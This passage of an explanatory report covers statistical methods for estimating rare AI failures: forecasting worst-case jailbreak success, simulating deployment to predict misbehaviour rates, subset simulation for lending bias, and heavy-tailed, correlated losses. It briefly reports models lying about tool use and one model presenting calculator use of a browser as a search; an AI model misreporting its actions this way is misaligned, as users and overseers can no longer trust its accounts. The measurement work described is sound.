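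Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but misses other ways of giving the same information. In a smaller test, Claude 3.5 Haiku wrote its answers freely. In 75% of cases, the researchers correctly predicted whether the worst request would succeed in more than half of attempts.

The forecast is for the worst of $n$ prompts from the same source as the test prompts. Jones and colleagues did not study what happens when users start writing differently. They note that the forecast is sensitive to which ten prompts happen to be the worst.

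### Rates in real use

A tester needs a sample of real inputs to estimate how often a failure will happen in real use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes taking past ChatGPT conversations, removing the last answer from each and having an unreleased model write a new one. Another model then checks the new answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about the use of a tool. The study covered about 1.3 million conversations from users who allow this use of their data.

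*Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, by Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, compares forecasts with the rates OpenAI measured after release. The forecasts were typically off by a factor of 1.5, though the largest errors were about ten times bigger. The worst forecast for GPT-5.4 was for its habit of using the web browser as a calculator and presenting this as a search. The forecast was 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, and the actual rate was 35.2. The researchers attribute most of the large errors to differences between the simulated and real environments, which engineers may be able to fix.

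For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each rate would stay the same as for the previous model. But it gave the better forecast for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates changed by at least half. The sample also excluded business accounts and software that calls the models directly, so the rates wouldn't apply to a hiring or lending tool that a company built on the same model.

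OpenAI does not expect the method to measure behaviours that occur less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest sampling more of the conversations likely to cause failures and then correcting for that choice. This would be a form of importance sampling, with the reweighting applied to the conversations instead of the answers.

### Rare cases of unequal treatment

No published study seems to use importance sampling or subset simulation to estimate how often a model treats otherwise identical people very differently. Chaudhary, Hu and colleagues (2025) come closest in *Certifying Counterfactual Bias in LLMs*. They draw random sets of prompts, with the prompts in each set differing only in the group mentioned, and calculate a 95% interval for the probability that a model's answers to a set are unbiased. But they use ordinary sampling, with 50 sets per interval. Even if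 the answers to all 50 are unbiased, the interval runs from 93% to 100%, so up to 7% of sets could still produce biased answers. The interval also doesn't account for mistakes by the software that detects bias, which agreed with human judges in 76% of cases on one of the two data sets.

A lender could adapt subset simulation by using the gap in a paired test as the measure of severity. Let $s_A(z)$ and $s_B(z)$ be the scores, from 0 to 1, that a model gives application $z$ under a name from group A and a name from group B. The rare event is a gap of at least 0.5 in favour of group A:

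$$s_A(z)-s_B(z)\ge 0.5$$

The search might go as follows:

| Step | New pairs | Result | Estimated probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 10% have a gap above 0.08 | 1 in 10 |
| 2 | 900 | 10% of pairs above 0.08 have a gap above 0.19 | 1 in 100 |
| 3 | 900 | 10% of pairs above 0.19 have a gap above 0.34 | 1 in 1,000 |
| 4 | 900 | 30% of pairs above 0.34 have a gap of at least 0.5 | 3 in 10,000 |

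At this rate, 300 in every million applicants would face a gap of 0.5 or more. Ordinary testing with the same number of pairs, 3,700, would find about one such case. Fitting a tail to those results, as in the previous section, would mean extrapolating to gaps of 0.5. Subset simulation produces examples for the lender to read. However, it needs a way to vary applications realistically, and the accuracy of its result depends on how accurately the lender describes a typical applicant. The lender would also have to run a second search to find gaps that favour group B.

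Random variation is a greater problem here than in an ordinary paired test. If a language model's scores vary between runs, a search for the largest gaps will pick up pairs whose scores differ only by chance. The lender can reduce this problem by averaging several runs for each application. It should also run the same search with identical names on both sides. If that search finds gaps of 0.5 in 2 of 10,000 pairs, random variation may explain most of the original 3 in 10,000.

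The lender could also do importance sampling without altering the model, by testing more of the applicants it suspects are at risk. Suppose 2% of applicants have short credit histories, and the lender draws half of its 1,000 test applications from them. Each failure in that half counts as $0.02/0.5=0.04$ of a failure, and each failure in the other half as $0.98/0.5=1.96$. If there are 25 failures among applicants with short histories and none in the other half, the estimated rate is $25\times0.04/1000$, or 0.1%. A single failure in the other half would nearly triple it to 0.3%. The estimate will therefore be very unstable if the lender has guessed wrong about where the failures are.

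### When a few cases cause most of the harm

The cost of a failure matters as much as its probability. Analysts often describe fat-tailed losses with a Pareto distribution, in which the chance of a loss greater than $x$ is

$$P(X>x)=\left(\frac{x_{\min}}{x}\right)^{\alpha}$$

Here $x_{\min}$ is the smallest possible loss and $\alpha$ is the tail index. A lower index means a heavier tail. (The index is 1 divided by the shape parameter from the previous section.) When $\alpha$ is greater than 1, the worst fraction $f$ of cases accounts for $f^{\,1-1/\alpha}$ of the total loss. With a minimum loss of $1,000, this gives:

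| Tail index | Average loss | Share of total from the worst 1% | Share of total from the worst 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | $1,500 | 5% | 1% |
| 1.5 | $3,000 | 22% | 10% |
| 1.1 | $11,000 | 66% | 53% |

With an index of 1.1, more than half the total comes from losses that occur less than once in 1,000 cases. A sample of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing none of them. Samples that miss them have an average loss of about $5,100, less than half the true average. In samples that happen to include an enormous loss, the average is far too high.

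Collecting more data helps much less when losses are heavy-tailed. For ordinary losses, four times as many cases halve the typical error in the average. Halving it takes eight times as many cases with a tail index of 1.5, and about 2,000 times as many with an index of 1.1. If the index is 1 or lower, the distribution has no finite average. *Deep catastrophic-risk-aware reinforcement learning* (2026) states the same condition for the average loss beyond a high threshold, which is finite only if the shape parameter (the reciprocal of the tail index) is below 1. Real losses have a ceiling, such as the total value of a company's loans, so their average is finite, but with an index this low it depends mainly on where that ceiling is.

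### One model, many simultaneous failures

A single wrong decision about a loan or a job usually does limited damage, but the total becomes very large when the same fault affects many people at once. Suppose each of 100 lenders has a 1% chance per year of a fault that wrongly refuses 1,000 applicants. If they use separate models and the faults are independent, the chance that ten or more are affected in the same year is less than one in ten million. If they all share one model, there is a 1% chance each year that the fault affects all 100 lenders and 100,000 people are wrongly refused. The expected number of wrong refusals is 1,000 a year in both cases.

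Past records are also a poor guide to shared faults. With a shared model, there is an 82% chance that 20 years of records would include no faults, whereas records from separate models over the same period would almost certainly include some.

Even a small correlation greatly reduces how much can be learned from a large number of decisions. If every pair of outcomes has correlation $\rho$, then $n$ decisions give an average only as precise as

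$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent ones. With a correlation of 0.001, a million decisions are worth about 1,000. The rule of three can therefore give false reassurance to someone who counts a million similar decisions by one model as a million independent tests.

Trout, Koyejo and colleagues (2026), in *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, report that three companies supply the models for more than 80% of deployments, and warn insurers that losses could be correlated. Customers who share a supplier may not share every fault, because they use different models, prompts and cut-offs. The hiring audits described earlier found that gaps can appear or vanish when the prompt changes. The strength of the correlation between failures therefore has to be measured. *Your SaaS Is an Insurance Product* (2026), which models the costs of AI services, says there are too few past AI catastrophes to estimate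 how extreme losses are correlated, and suggests using data from events such as cloud outages.

### Are AI harms fat-tailed?

Estimating a tail index takes many large losses. A common method, the Hill estimator, takes the $k$ losses above a high threshold $u$ and calculates

$$\hat\alpha=\frac{k}{\sum_{i=1}^{k}\ln(x_i/u)}$$

The standard error of the estimated tail index $\alpha$ is about $\alpha/\sqrt{k}$, where $k$ is the number of large losses used. With 50 large losses and an estimate of 1.5, the 95% interval runs from about 1.1 to 1.9. The worst 1% of cases could therefore account for anywhere from 11% of total losses (if $\alpha$ is 1.9) to 66% (if it is 1.1). The choice of threshold for counting a loss as large adds more uncertainty.

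Insurers face this problem even with good records. *Statistics of Extremes for the Insurance Industry* (2025) reports estimates for marine liability claims that correspond to a tail index between about 0.9 and 1.25, a range too wide to settle whether the average claim is finite.

For AI, the records needed for such an estimate barely exist. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026) analyses 1,498 incidents, including 243 classed as discrimination and toxicity. But its severity ratings run from 1 to 5, and a 5 isn't necessarily five times as bad as a 1. Calculating a tail index requires quantities, such as amounts of money or numbers of people, that these ratings don't provide.

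Other work assumes a heavy tail instead of measuring one. *Threshold Crossings as Tail Events for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025) proves that losses have a Pareto-like tail if harm jumps in a particular way past a critical level. It has no loss data showing that real harms behave this way. *Statistical Scenario Modelling and Lookalike Distributions for Multi-Variate AI Risk* (2025) starts with data from a non-AI system, such as a warehouse robot, and adds a small chance of an extreme AI failure. Experts choose both that chance and the heaviness of the tail.

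Trout and colleagues point out that the most serious AI incidents have become worse, from a chatbot that invented a refund policy in 2022 to lawsuits over deaths in 2025. The lead author works for a company that underwrites AI risks, though the many contributors include academics and AI developers. The trend is evidence that the worst cases have become more serious, but it doesn't establish a fat tail. AI use also grew rapidly in those years, and the largest loss tends to grow with the number of cases even if the distribution stays the same. With a tail index of 1.5, for example, the largest loss is typically 4.6 times as big when there are ten times as many cases.

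The most useful missing figures on unequal treatment are how many people each fault affected and how much they lost. Until someone collects them, a lender can calculate its expected losses under different assumptions about the tail index. If it expects 100 faults a year and each costs at least $1,000, the expected annual cost is $150,000 with a tail index of 3, $300,000 with an index of 1.5, and $1.1 million with an index of 1.1.
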